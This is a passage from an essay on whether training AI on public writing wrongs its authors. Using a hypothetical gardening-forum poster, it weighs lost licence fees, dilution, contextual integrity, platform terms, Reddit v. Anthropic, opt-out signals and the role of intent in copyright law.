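The authors in Kadrey focused mainly on another loss, the fees they might have earned by licensing their books for training. Trade groups have since made the same argument. In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance, which represents creators and copyright owners, filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs in the New York litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft. It denied that training has a transformative purpose and argued that the question would not be settled even if it did. It also argued that robust markets for training licences exist and that courts should count harm to them. It cited deals including Amazon's with The New York Times, OpenAI's with the publisher Axel Springer, and Stability AI's with Universal Music and Warner Music.

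These deals show that some companies will pay, though they reveal less about the price of training alone. In earlier comments, the Copyright Alliance (2025) said its members license works for both training and retrieval. A newspaper's current articles may be worth a great deal for retrieval even if its archive adds little to a model.

In Kadrey, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected lost licence fees as circular. Every copier who doesn't pay deprives the owner of a fee, so if the missing fee counted as harm, owners would win on the fourth fair use factor every time, even against a reviewer who quoted a paragraph. Courts therefore ignore lost fees for transformative uses. The moral argument from lost fees is circular in the same way, because an author has lost a fee only if the copier owed one, and that is the point in dispute.

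Record companies reply that the danger of circularity disappears once a licensing market exists, because the lost fee is then an actual price that other buyers pay. The Recording Industry Association of America makes this argument in its *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a suit by music publishers against Anthropic. Madigan makes a related point about Google Books, where the court noted that no market existed for licences to build searchable databases.

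An existing market for licences makes the loss easier to measure, but it doesn't show that the developer had to pay. Companies buy licences for several reasons, including convenient access to good files and protection from lawsuits. If newspapers started paying for short quotations in book reviews out of caution, that would not make it wrong for a reviewer to quote without paying.

But Chhabria's rule also assumes that the use is transformative. He excluded the fee because he had already found that it was, and the Copyright Alliance disputes that finding. Bruni warns against treating a speculative market as proof of harm, and also against dismissing a real market because a transformative use needs no licence. A lost fee is better evidence of how much an author is owed than of whether the author is owed anything, so the case for asking permission needs a different basis.

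### Dilution as a collective harm

Sag accepts neither lost fees on this scale nor dilution. On dilution, Sag argues that copyright protects expression and does not protect authors from competition as such. A new novel written with AI may take readers from older ones without being an infringing substitute for any of them. The Justice Department's filing took the same position, citing Edward Lee's argument that a genre is an idea, which nobody can own. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), from a civil liberties group that intervenes in many technology cases, also denies that copyright law recognises dilution as a harm.

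This objection arises because each copyright covers one work, while dilution results from copying millions of works together. If a developer removed a single romance novel from its dataset, that novel's author would face the same competition. A novelist whose books the developer never copied faces it too, but has no claim. A comedian whose memoir the developer did copy may lose nothing, because her readers want her memoir in particular. Individual copyright claims would therefore pay people according to what the developer copied, which is only loosely related to who lost readers.

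Chhabria replied to part of this, citing Sag's earlier work. He said that books on the same subject or in the same genre can take sales from the originals, and so reduce the incentive to write, even if they don't closely resemble them. He also thought the competition differed from that in *Sega v. Accolade*, because a language model writes better for having learned from the expression in books, while Accolade's games gained nothing from the creative expression in Sega's code.

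The fourth factor already addresses the smallness of each contribution by requiring courts to ask what would happen if everyone copied as the defendant did. Similarly, a fishing boat that ignores its quota does wrong even if its own catch makes no visible difference to the stock. The same reasoning can explain why a developer shouldn't escape responsibility because any one book hardly mattered.

Paying writers for copied works does not help a novelist whose books nobody copied. A collective scheme might, if it paid writers in a field without tracing the harm to each book. The Copyright Office was open to collective approaches if gaps in voluntary licensing persisted, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, but a scheme for licensing works would not necessarily pay people whose works nobody used. Payment based only on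 lost readers resembles support for workers displaced by a machine. There may be good reasons for such support, but they don't depend on the developer having acted like an unauthorised publisher.

### A post that never had a market

These theories fit Ruth's case badly. She sold nothing, so machine-written advice can't reduce her sales. Nor would anyone have negotiated a licence for one 700-word post. Sag thinks licensing will never extend to the trillions of tokens that the most advanced models need, and expects it only for concentrated, high-value sources such as the discussion site Reddit. A platform like that can sell access to its archive and point to a lost fee when a developer takes the archive without paying, but the people who wrote the posts usually can't.

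A professional who published a book about raised beds might have a claim for dilution, since Chhabria named gardening books as likely to be harmed. Ruth gave away much the same advice, and the same chatbot may draw readers from both, but only the professional has sales figures to show a court.

Courts may infer market harm when a defendant merely duplicates a work for commercial purposes, but Chhabria refused to infer it for training. Suppose the reposting site carries advertisements and its link sends Ruth fifty new readers, while she loses fifty to the chatbot. A court might infer harm from the repost and demand proof of harm from the training, although on the replacement view only the training harmed her.

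Bruni raises the concern that, even without substitution, a developer may extract expressive value from people's works without restoring the incentives that led them to write. This comes closer to Ruth's position, although she never wrote for money. If other gardeners take their questions to a chatbot, the replies to her posts will stop, and she may see no point in writing another. She would have lost what she wanted in return for her work, but those replies never had a price that a court could use to measure the harm.

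## The view that training breaks the terms on which people posted

Ruth Hallam posted her piece on a forum where gardeners answer each other. Nobody wrote down what other members could do with it, but they more or less understood that they would read her advice, try it, argue with it and perhaps thank her. Some people object to training AI on posts like hers because it breaks this understanding, regardless of how it affects her readership.

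Blood donors would have a similar complaint if a hospital sold their blood to a cosmetics company. They would lose nothing from the sale, and they had already given the blood away, but they gave it to treat patients. Ruth could likewise object that the developer, without telling her, used her writing for a purpose other than the one she shared it for. She could object even if no chatbot ever repeated a sentence of hers and every gardener kept visiting the forum.

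People seem to mind a good deal that they weren't warned. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which draws on complaints about AI from social media, includes one from a person who had just learned that two years of users' comments and posts had been used for training through a platform's partnership with an AI company. Another person tried to opt out, and the company wanted screenshots showing that its models held the person's information.

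### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers the best-known account of such unwritten terms, the theory of contextual integrity. She argues that each social setting has its own norms about how information should move, and that people misuse information when they move it against the norms of the setting where someone shared it. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's symptom, for example, but not the patient's employer. Nissenbaum rejects the idea that information is either private or public, and that anybody may do anything with it once it is public.

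To describe a flow of information, one has to specify the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person it is about), the type of information and the conditions of the transfer, such as confidentiality or consent. A change in any of these can break a norm even if the rest stay the same. In Ruth's case they look like this:

| | Forum post | Repost on another gardening site | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
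| Sender | Ruth | The other site's owner | A scraper's operator |
| Recipient | Gardeners, who may write back | Other gardeners | A developer, whose software processes the text |
| Subject | Ruth | Ruth | Ruth, perhaps without her name |
| Type of information | Gardening advice and her illness | The same | The same, used as a sample of language |
| Conditions | Ruth can see the replies and delete the post | Ruth can't delete the copy | Ruth can't delete the copy and probably never hears of it |

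Training changes the recipient most, because posts shared with other gardeners go to a company. If the dataset is public, like the collections of Bluesky posts and fan fiction that people have put online for developers, strangers can read the posts too.

A different repost would reverse the comparison. Suppose Ruth also belongs to an online support group for people with arthritis, and tells the group she is hiding from her employer how bad her hands have become. Another member sends a screenshot to her manager. The post has gained only one reader, but that reader can fire her. Training on the same post would also break the group's norms, but her manager would learn nothing from it unless a model's output later revealed her secret. Under contextual integrity, then, whether training is worse than reposting depends on who receives the post and what they could do with it.

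For Nissenbaum, a break with existing norms counts against a practice at first, but the practice may still be acceptable if it serves people's interests and the aims of the setting better than the old norms did. Treating every break as wrong would condemn almost any new practice. Search engines probably surprised the members of early forums, who then came to welcome the readers they brought. A chatbot that tells people with bad knees how high to build their garden beds serves the forum's aim of spreading advice, but not its aim of keeping gardeners talking to each other.

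Purpose is not one of the five parameters. It can be one of the conditions of a transfer, as when a patient lets a hospital use a scan only for treatment, but the theory doesn't require anyone to state it. Researchers who test the theory often add purpose as a separate variable, and it has a large effect.

### How people judge uses of their posts

In a study that *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises, Tran and colleagues measured such norms by asking 300 American ChatGPT users to rate, from 0 to 100, how acceptable it was to share a person's chatbot conversations in different scenarios. The recipients included university researchers, insurance companies and governments, and the purposes included advertising, research on AI risk and training future models. The recipient and the purpose affected the ratings most. Consent and anonymity raised the ratings but did not fully make up for a recipient and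 purpose that people disliked. People expect more privacy for a chat than for a public post, so the results may not carry over to Ruth's case.

Two studies from before ChatGPT asked about social media posts, but in the context of academic research. Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton's *Measuring Americans' Comfort With Research Uses of Their Social Media Data* gave scenarios to American Facebook users, whose comfort depended on the purpose, the type of content, the researcher's field and whether people knew about the collection. Fiesler and Proferes surveyed Twitter users and found that few had known researchers could use their public tweets. Most thought researchers should not do so without consent, though their views varied with who was doing the research and what it was about. According to Lab Manager's *The Data Debacle*, it also mattered whether researchers took one tweet or a person's whole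 history, and whether they named the author. The article calls Twitter "a one-way mirror", in contrast to a place where people can see an observer and walk away.

More recent surveys ask about AI training directly. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry. Among the public, 90 per cent opposed training on public data without "explicit informed consent" and 4 per cent supported it. Practitioners were more divided, with 64 per cent against and 31 per cent in favour. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may see licensing as a burden and may gain financially from faster development. They recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey exchange, and most respondents lived in Europe, so the percentages don't represent any country's population. The wording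 probably raised opposition too, because people rarely approve of something when a question points out that it is done without their consent.

The privacy group noyb (2025) commissioned the Gallup Institute to poll 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Almost 75 per cent had heard of Meta's plan to train on users' data, and only 7 per cent wanted it to use theirs. But noyb campaigns against the plan, and the 7 per cent leaves out people who don't want the training but wouldn't mind it much. *Training AI on User-Generated Content* cites a poll in which large majorities of Americans wanted AI firms to pay the creators of training data, but warns that the group behind the poll campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI.

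None of these studies asked people to compare training on a post with reposting it, and no published study appears to have done so. The surveys give fairly good evidence that many people object to training without consent, but they don't show that people think it worse than reposting without consent, which might also have drawn 90 per cent opposition. A better study would describe one post and vary only what happened to it, from quotation in a newspaper to training.

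### What users agreed to

Platforms can reply that their users consented. Under the Reddit agreement that took effect on 16 September 2024, users keep ownership of their posts but give the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to copy, change and display them anywhere in the world. Reddit can pass these rights on and let its partners publish the posts. It can remove metadata, and users give up any claim to credit. That year the company added a sentence saying the licence covers AI training, and presented it as an example of what the licence already allowed. Redact, which sells software for deleting old posts, quotes the same sentence from the version of 1 July 2026.

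X named training in its terms at about the same time. The terms that took effect on 15 November 2024, reproduced in X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report* (2025), allow X to train AI models on posts, "whether generative or another type". The same sentence allows X to supply posts to other companies for "syndication, broadcast, distribution, repost, promotion or publication". Users receive no money, because the terms treat access to X as sufficient compensation.

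Social Media Today reported that the wording on AI was new and that users outside the European Union could not opt out. In its *Privacy Center*, X described a related change to the privacy policy as a clarification, and directed users to information about controlling whether it used their data to train its chatbot, Grok. X had announced the new terms a month in advance, with a banner and a notice in the app.

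A clarification implies that users had permitted training all along. That may be correct as a reading of a broad licence, but a licence can cover a use that nobody had thought of when they clicked "accept". Agreeing to such a licence is weak evidence that users accepted that use in a morally relevant sense. Loakman and Lin make a related point about companies burying important terms in legal language.

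Users may also lose too much by refusing. *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard, 2026) gives the example of Meta, which trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007. In many countries users have no practical way to opt out. An artist who leaves Instagram may lose most of her audience, so her agreement to the terms shows mainly that she needs the platform.

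These licences permit both training and reposting, so they cannot explain why the two would be morally different. It is hard to see why clicking "accept" would make it acceptable to train on someone's posts but not to let a partner company republish them without the author's name, or the reverse. The licences also don't cover a developer that scrapes the site without the platform's permission.

### Reddit v. Anthropic

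On 4 June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court, accusing it of scraping posts to train Claude. Reddit's users own their posts, and Reddit did not claim copyright infringement. It sued for breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, here Reddit's servers), interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). According to MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*, Reddit alleged that Anthropic's bots visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them.

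Anthropic moved the case to a federal court in July 2025, arguing that it was really about copyright. Federal copyright law overrides state claims that protect equivalent rights, so a state claim survives only if it depends on something more than copying. Whether the case was about copyright mattered because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract. Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to the state court on 30 March 2026, finding that Reddit's claims rested on wrongs other than copying, including breaches of "contractual restrictions on the method and purpose of access".

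That ruling decided only where the parties would argue the case. Thompson wrote that Reddit's user agreement bound Anthropic, but she was relying on Reddit's allegations. Anthropic's lawyer had called the supposed contract only "an allegation of a bargain". When Rijo wrote in late September 2026, Anthropic had not yet had to answer the claims on their merits.

Contract law comes closer than fair use to the moral complaint that training breaks the terms on which people posted. Reddit has to show that Anthropic accepted its terms and broke them, not that anybody read the posts in Claude's answers or that Reddit lost a sale. Reddit's agreement lets crawlers visit as the site's robots.txt file allows but forbids scraping without written consent, so two companies could download the same page and only one would break the contract.

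But Reddit sets the terms, and it sells licences for training. If it wins its case, a user who hates having her posts used for training will gain little, since a paying developer can use the same posts for the same purpose. A test based on those terms separates developers that Reddit has approved from those it hasn't, which matches what users expected only where Reddit's terms do.

The claim about Reddit's contracts with its users fits the moral complaint better. According to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026), Thompson read this claim as being about users' privacy rights under those contracts. Reddit requires licensed developers to connect to a system that notifies them when a user deletes a post, but unlicensed scrapers get no notice. A company representative told Fortune (2025) that the licensing deals protect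 "the right to delete your content".

This is a condition of transfer in Nissenbaum's sense, and Ruth would care about it if she later wanted to hide her arthritis. It only partly protects her, because a developer that deletes its copy doesn't undo the training already done. Since the licence is irrevocable, she would also be relying on whatever Reddit negotiated with each buyer.

### Machine-readable signals

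A site's owner can also state its terms in a form that software reads. The oldest method is robots.txt, a text file that lists the pages named crawlers should leave alone, though crawlers can ignore it. Its rules are set by crawler rather than by purpose, so an owner who wants a site to appear in search results but not be used for training has to know what each crawler is for. Blocking Common Crawl's crawler, for example, keeps a site out of an archive that both researchers and AI developers use.

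Newer signals let owners specify which uses they allow. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare introduced Content Signals, which let an owner add a line such as "ai-train=no" to robots.txt without refusing search engines. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, began work that year on a common vocabulary for AI preferences and a standard way of attaching them to content. Creative Commons, known for its free copyright licences, proposed signals that set conditions for AI use. An owner could ask for credit, for a contribution to the creator or the wider commons, or for the resulting system to be open. Such conditions are closer than a plain yes or no to the terms on which people share things.

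Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, measured how often sites use such signals. In October 2026 Lawenda crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites from Common Crawl's lists. The share that opted out of training ranged from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic. Large news publishers opt out more often. In an earlier study that Lawenda cites, 48 per cent of the top news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

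Lawenda compared each file with templates from website builders and hosting companies, and found that default settings, rather than site owners' own decisions, produced 78 per cent of the Czech opt-outs. Between 60 and 95 per cent of a supplier's sites carried the signal when the supplier opted customers out by default, compared with at most 2.1 per cent when owners had to switch it on. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". This makes it hard to infer owners' wishes from the presence or absence of an opt-out, because in either case they may have left the default settings alone without thinking about AI.

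The lists also understate how many sites opt out, because Common Crawl cannot record sites that block its crawler. Lawenda compared Common Crawl's list with a random sample of registered Slovak domains and found that the list missed about a third of the opt-outs.

Ruth has less say than any of these owners, because she can't edit the forum's robots.txt. She could write "no AI training" at the end of her post, but a crawler might not recognise the sentence. Even if the forum opted out for her, the opt-out would cover only the forum's pages. If another site reposted her piece without an opt-out, a scraper could collect it there for training while obeying every opt-out it found.

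### Whether publishing gives up control over learning

X's terms advise people to post only what they are "comfortable sharing with others", which points to a serious objection to this view. Anyone who publishes something invites strangers to learn from it and can't choose who they are or what they do with what they learn. If a landscaping company reads Ruth's piece and starts selling raised beds, it hasn't broken any terms. Perhaps she gave up control over who learns from her piece and how they use it when she posted it in public, and a developer is just another stranger she invited to learn from it.

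*Training AI on User-Generated Content* discusses a similar point that the legal scholars Oren Bracha and Talha Syed make about authors generally. Even if a text is full of its author's personality, they argue, this supports her control over writing it, not over how people use it after publication. The note replies that many creators find training so repugnant that the law may give them a right to refuse it anyway. That seems hasty, since many novelists find hostile reviews repugnant and nobody thinks they may forbid such reviews.

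A better reply is that posting publicly implies consent only to the uses people would ordinarily think it invites. The philosopher James McIntyre, whose argument Bozenhard summarises, says a website can welcome readers and refuse crawlers, just as an art gallery can welcome visitors and ban cameras. This answers the objection without restricting anybody's learning, but the right to refuse belongs to whoever runs the site. Most people on a platform have to accept its rules, as most artists have to accept a gallery's, though a famous artist may be able to bargain.

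Others point to scale. In an interview quoted in Copyright Alliance's *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd*, the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg rejects the comparison with human learning because machines make copies "on a very, very big scale". The norms of public forums did develop among readers who could read only so much and forgot most of it. A program can collect everything Ruth has posted in 15 years, and the Twitter users in Fiesler and Proferes's survey recognised that this is different from reading one piece. But scale also makes her single post about raised beds a tiny part of the dataset, so this reply is stronger for a person's collected posts, or for a whole forum, than for one post.

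Bozenhard replies that a model is not a person. People who learn from others' work bear what Bozenhard calls "inspirational responsibility". Others can ask them to explain how they used the work, praise them for doing something new with it, or blame them for failing to give credit. Nobody can hold a model responsible in these ways, and Bozenhard fears that creative communities will suffer if the expectation of responsibility disappears.

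This does identify something Ruth loses, because a gardener who borrowed her design might have thanked her. But a search engine isn't a person either, and few people think it wrongs them by indexing a public post. The people who build a model can also answer for what they put into it. Bozenhard anticipates this point and worries that responsibility would be spread across too many of them. That would make it harder to decide whom to blame, but it wouldn't show that the copying was wrong. Bozenhard also leaves open what kind of property right would follow from the idea.

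The reply from reasonable expectation is more promising, though people can expect a use, in the sense of predicting it, without wanting it. Most of the Meta users in noyb's poll could predict that the company would train on their data, because they had heard of the plan, but hardly any of them wanted it. In *I Feel Like All of This Is Already Happening Anyways?*, Lenhart and Shilton (2025) interviewed young adults about researchers' access to TikTok data and asked how well contextual integrity works when people may not know about a use. Their title sounds more like resignation than consent. If a reasonable expectation were only a prediction, a company could make any use acceptable by announcing it and waiting for people to get used to it.

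It has to mean what people are entitled to expect, given what the setting is for and what others have told them. Even then, the date of a post matters. Someone who wrote on a gardening forum in 2012 had no reason to think about language models. Someone who posts the same words in 2026, after being clearly notified and when she could use another forum, has a much weaker complaint about training. She would still have good reason to object if a fellow member sent the post to her employer.

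## The view that intent is the wrong thing to test

The member who sends Ruth Hallam's post to her employer might want to get her fired, or might hope that the employer will buy her a better chair. Hallam could reasonably object either way, because her manager now knows what she was hiding. Some philosophers think most acts are like this. We can learn a lot about people from their aims, on this view, but those aims seldom determine whether an act was permissible. If they are right, a court deciding a case about reposting or AI training is usually asking the wrong question when it asks what the copier intended.

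### Double effect and its critics

The doctrine of double effect takes the opposite view. Philosophers usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker in self-defence as long as they aim only to save their own lives. According to the doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional version with four conditions, all of which an act has to meet:

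1. the act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral;
2. the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means of producing the good one;
4. the good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

The usual illustration of the doctrine of double effect is a pair of bomber pilots. One bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill people who live nearby. The other bombs in order to kill those people, because their deaths will frighten the enemy into surrendering. Even if the two raids kill the same number, the doctrine forbids the second and may permit the first.

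The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot who asks in advance whether he may drop his bombs. In a passage quoted in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan, 2009), she finds it absurd to answer that this depends on his intentions, as if he should decide by "looking inward". The reasons that matter are facts about the world, such as what the target factory makes and how many people live beside it. Thomson also describes a doctor who dislikes a dying patient. The patient wants a fatal drug because nothing else will relieve the pain, and the doctor gives it with relish. That relish is a serious fault in the doctor, but the patient shouldn't have to wait for a kinder one.

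T. M. Scanlon tries to explain why the doctrine is nevertheless tempting. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000), he distinguishes between using a moral principle to decide what to do and using it afterwards to assess how someone decided. If a man breaks a promise for money, critics will rightly mention his greed, but the act was wrong because he had promised. Bombing civilians to spread terror is wrong because nothing justifies killing them, and the pilot's state of mind is a sign of that. Scanlon thinks people notice the bad reasoning and mistake it for what made the act wrong.

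### Two firms with the same files

Suppose two firms each copy a whole gardening forum and train identical models on it. The first wants to give gardeners quick answers. It expects the forum to lose visitors and regrets this. The second wants the forum to close so that gardeners will have nowhere else to ask and will pay for its app. Both release the same app at the same price, and the forum loses the same number of visitors to each.

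Double effect gives a reason to judge the second firm more harshly, since it uses the forum's decline as a means to profit. For Thomson and Scanlon, the second firm is worse in character, but the two acts are equally permissible or impermissible. Ruth loses the same readers to both firms, so any good objection she has to the second firm's copying also applies to the first's, even if the first firm expresses regret.

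Thomson and Scanlon seem right about this pair, partly because competitors may usually aim at this kind of harm. Double effect concerns grave harms such as death, and a bakery doesn't wrong anybody by hoping to put the bakery across the road out of business. McMahan, who defends the moral relevance of intention, makes a similar point. People who share his view need only object to acting on wrongful aims. They can accept merely unattractive ones, such as saving an enemy's life to keep an inheritance out of a political rival's campaign. Most developers want money, prestige or a better model. Even if intention matters as much as McMahan thinks, these aims would hardly ever make permissible copying impermissible.

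It may also be impossible to say what a firm intended. When a chatbot answers a question about raised beds, the user no longer has a reason to ask it on the forum. Did the first firm intend that, or only foresee it? The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the problem of closeness, and philosophers have not agreed on a solution. It also reports research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. A juror who already dislikes AI companies might therefore find a bad intention where another juror finds a side effect, and each finding would only reflect a verdict the juror had reached on other grounds.

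Philosophers still disagree about whether intentions affect what is permissible. McMahan concedes that double effect has probably become a minority view among moral philosophers, but he thinks Thomson's pilot example misrepresents it. In his view, nobody has to inspect his own mind to find out what is permissible. A pilot who already plans to terrorise civilians can ask whether he may bomb for that reason, and the answer is no. S. Matthew Liao argues in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility* (2012) that the best-known examples against the relevance of intention contain confounding factors, and that intentions matter once those factors are removed.

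### When an aim changes what happens next

The example of the two firms is artificial because they behave identically for ever, whereas real firms with different aims soon act differently. If the forum recovered, the first firm would probably be pleased and might add links to it, while the second would look for another way to destroy it. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman describes people as planning creatures whose plans "help guide our later conduct". A firm's plan for its copies is therefore good evidence of what it will do with them.

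The best reason to care about a copier's intent is that it helps predict what the copying will lead to, and Scanlon accepts this reason. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, explains that Scanlon gives intentions "predictive significance" because they affect an act's likely consequences. Intent is therefore useful mainly before those consequences can be observed. If Ruth asked a court to stop a scraper before anyone had trained a model, the firm's plans would be most of the evidence. Once the firm has sold a chatbot for two years, the court can examine the chatbot. A plan to build a search index rather than a text generator is also much better evidence of later use than the reason behind the plan, such as profit or curiosity.

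Scanlon also allows that a false impression of someone's intentions can make an act wrong. He imagines telling his troubles to an apparently sympathetic friend who secretly plans to turn them into a comic novel. The friend does wrong by letting him keep talking under a false belief. Someone who posed as a fellow patient on Ruth's forum to draw out stories for a dataset would wrong her in the same way. A scraper that downloads her public page gives her no such impression, so this argument applies to few of the people who collect training data.

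Lillehammer gives a harder case, in which someone tells your friends a true and embarrassing story about you purely to humiliate you. Lillehammer thinks the intention is part of the act, and that calling the act deliberate humiliation is enough to explain what is wrong with it. This fits the former colleague who reposts Ruth's 700 words out of spite. In practice, the colleague's caption, timing and choice of readers would usually show the spite, and a kind friend's repost would differ in all of them. But even if the two posts were identical, it would be natural to say that only the colleague had humiliated her.

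If Lillehammer is right, intention matters more for reposting than for training. A person can repost someone's writing to insult or threaten them, but a developer that trains on billions of pages has no attitude towards Ruth. Its lack of malice is a rather weak defence, because it never noticed her.

### Infringement without fault, and damages with it

American copyright law handles states of mind much as Thomson would. Liability for direct infringement is strict, meaning the owner need not prove intent or knowledge, but the copier's state of mind matters when the court sets damages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), an owner who wins may choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 10,000 works, awards would range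 from $7.5 million to $1.5 billion.

Courts generally treat copying as wilful in this sense if the copier knew that it was unlawful or recklessly ignored a high risk that it was. Copying on purpose, as every developer does with its training data, is not enough. A firm that copied deliberately but sincerely and reasonably believed in its fair use defence might lose the case and still avoid the higher range.

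The same division applies to reposting and training, so it doesn't favour either. Blame may affect how much an infringer owes, but it doesn't decide whether the author has a claim. If the owner of the other gardening site honestly thought Ruth's post was free to reuse, they still infringed her copyright, but they may owe less than an owner who laughed at her complaint.

### Bad faith and stolen copies

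The role of intent in fair use is less clear-cut. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), The Nation magazine had obtained an unauthorised copy of former President Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir and rushed to publish an article quoting from it. Time magazine, which had bought the right to publish the first excerpt, then cancelled its own article and refused to pay the remaining $12,500. The Supreme Court ruled against The Nation. It said that fair use presupposes good faith, and noted that the magazine had knowingly used a "purloined manuscript". In language close to that of the doctrine of double effect, it also said that taking the right of first publication was "not merely the incidental effect but the intended purpose" of the article.

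Yet the Court hardly needed the editor's bad intent to rule against The Nation, because the magazine had published the newsworthy parts before Ford could, and Time had withdrawn its money. An editor who believed that Ford had approved the leak would have done the same damage by publishing them.

Lower courts continued to weigh bad faith. In *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), critics of a company that sold self-improvement courses published analyses that quoted its confidential manual. They had obtained the manual through a former participant who had signed a secrecy agreement. A federal appeals court assumed that the critics knew about the agreement and counted this against them under the first fair use factor. It still found that their use was probably fair, because they quoted the manual to criticise it. Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the result but would have dropped bad faith from the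 analysis.

The Supreme Court moved towards Jacobs's position in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from the Java programming platform for its Android phones, and Oracle argued that it had acted in bad faith. The Court called scepticism about whether bad faith matters "justifiable", and quoted a judge's remark that copyright is "not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved". But it declined to say whether good faith is ever a helpful question, because the other evidence favoured Google strongly enough to decide the case without it.

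Thomson Reuters refused ROSS a licence, then argued on appeal that the start-up had acted in bad faith by getting Westlaw material through a contractor, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted…* (2026). The refusal alone should not count for much. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the rap group 2 Live Crew asked for permission to parody a Roy Orbison song and went ahead after the publisher refused. The Supreme Court held that this did not weigh against the group, since a fair use needs no permission. Any bad faith on ROSS's part would have to lie in how it got around the refusal.

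In its October 2026 brief against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance argues that knowingly using pirated sources should "weigh heavily against fair use". It cites *NXIVM* and a September article by its chief executive, Keith Kupferschmid, on the doctrine of unclean hands, which lets a court refuse to help a party that behaved wrongly in the matter before it. The doctrine would count against an AI developer that knowingly took books from a pirate library, even if its later use of them was harmless.

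The first two rulings on training with books differ on piracy, as Bruni notes. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* treated the pirated library as a separate use and condemned it. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a step towards training, with the same transformative purpose. He thought the piracy might matter more if the downloads had helped the people who ran the pirate libraries.

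Chhabria's reason is better than an appeal to unclean hands because it identifies someone the downloading might harm. A lost sale would be another such reason. Neither reason depends on what the developer knew, since a careless engineer who mistook a pirate library for a legal archive would cause the same harm. Knowledge seems more relevant to the size of the award, and the wilfulness rule already takes it into account there.

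Unclean hands also has little to do with the difference between reposting and training, since a site can repost a book it bought and a developer can train on one it stole. The doctrine would help Ruth mainly if the forum had blocked the scraper and the scraper's operator had disguised it to get in, and even then the forum would have the stronger complaint.

### What artists say they meant

Courts have also disagreed about whether to credit a copier's good aims. In *Blanch v. Koons* (2006), the artist Jeff Koons had copied a pair of legs from a fashion photograph by Andrea Blanch and painted them dangling over a landscape of desserts. Koons said in a sworn statement that he used such images to comment on the mass media and the appetites they create. The appeals court relied on this explanation when it found the painting transformative, but added that an artist doesn't need a well-expressed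 theory to qualify for fair use.

That approach rewards people who can explain themselves or hire someone to do it. Seven years later, in *Cariou v. Prince*, the same court considered Richard Prince's altered versions of Patrick Cariou's photographs of Rastafarians. Prince testified that he had no particular message, but the court still found 25 of the 30 works transformative. It said a work should be judged by how it appears to "the reasonable observer", and not simply by what the artist says about it. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, the Supreme Court later rejected subjective intent as the measure of purpose.

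Developers have good reason to describe their aims as persuasively as Koons did. A company can say it copied Ruth's post to model the English language, or to help disabled gardeners, and both statements may be sincere. A court that ignores such statements needs other evidence, and a reasonable observer can't look at a training run the way they can look at a painting. Judges have to examine how the company selected its data, what it told its engineers, and the finished product. This evidence may also include statements of intent, but it is mainly useful for showing what the company did.

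### Knowledge of someone else's copy

In *GS Media v. Sanoma* (2016), the EU Court of Justice considered what a website knew when it helped spread copies made by others. The Dutch site GeenStijl had posted links to leaked Playboy photographs that were already on a file-hosting site, and it kept posting links after the publisher complained. GeenStijl had not copied the photographs itself.

The Court held that such a link counts as a communication to the public if the person posting it knew, or could reasonably have known, that the work was published without the owner's consent. If the person posts links for financial gain, a court must presume that knowledge unless the person shows otherwise. Two people could therefore post the same link to an unauthorised copy of Ruth's piece, and only the one who knew it was unauthorised might be liable.

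This is a real exception to the pattern, but it concerns knowledge more than intent. GeenStijl might have wanted to amuse its readers or to annoy Playboy, and the Court didn't need to know which. Motive matters only through the presumption, which assumes that people who post links for profit can be expected to check them. Blame aside, the rule makes sense because ordinary users can't investigate the rights in every page they link to, and strict liability would make them afraid to link at all. That reason applies less to a site that copies Ruth's whole post, since the site can at least see what it is copying.

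### Pastiche without an intention

The Court of Justice rejected a test of intention in *Pelham II*, which it decided on 14 April 2026. Two composers and the producer Moses Pelham's company had looped about two seconds of rhythm from a 1977 track by the German band Kraftwerk under a new song. EU law permits some copying "for the purpose of" pastiche, and a German court had asked whether the user must intend a pastiche.

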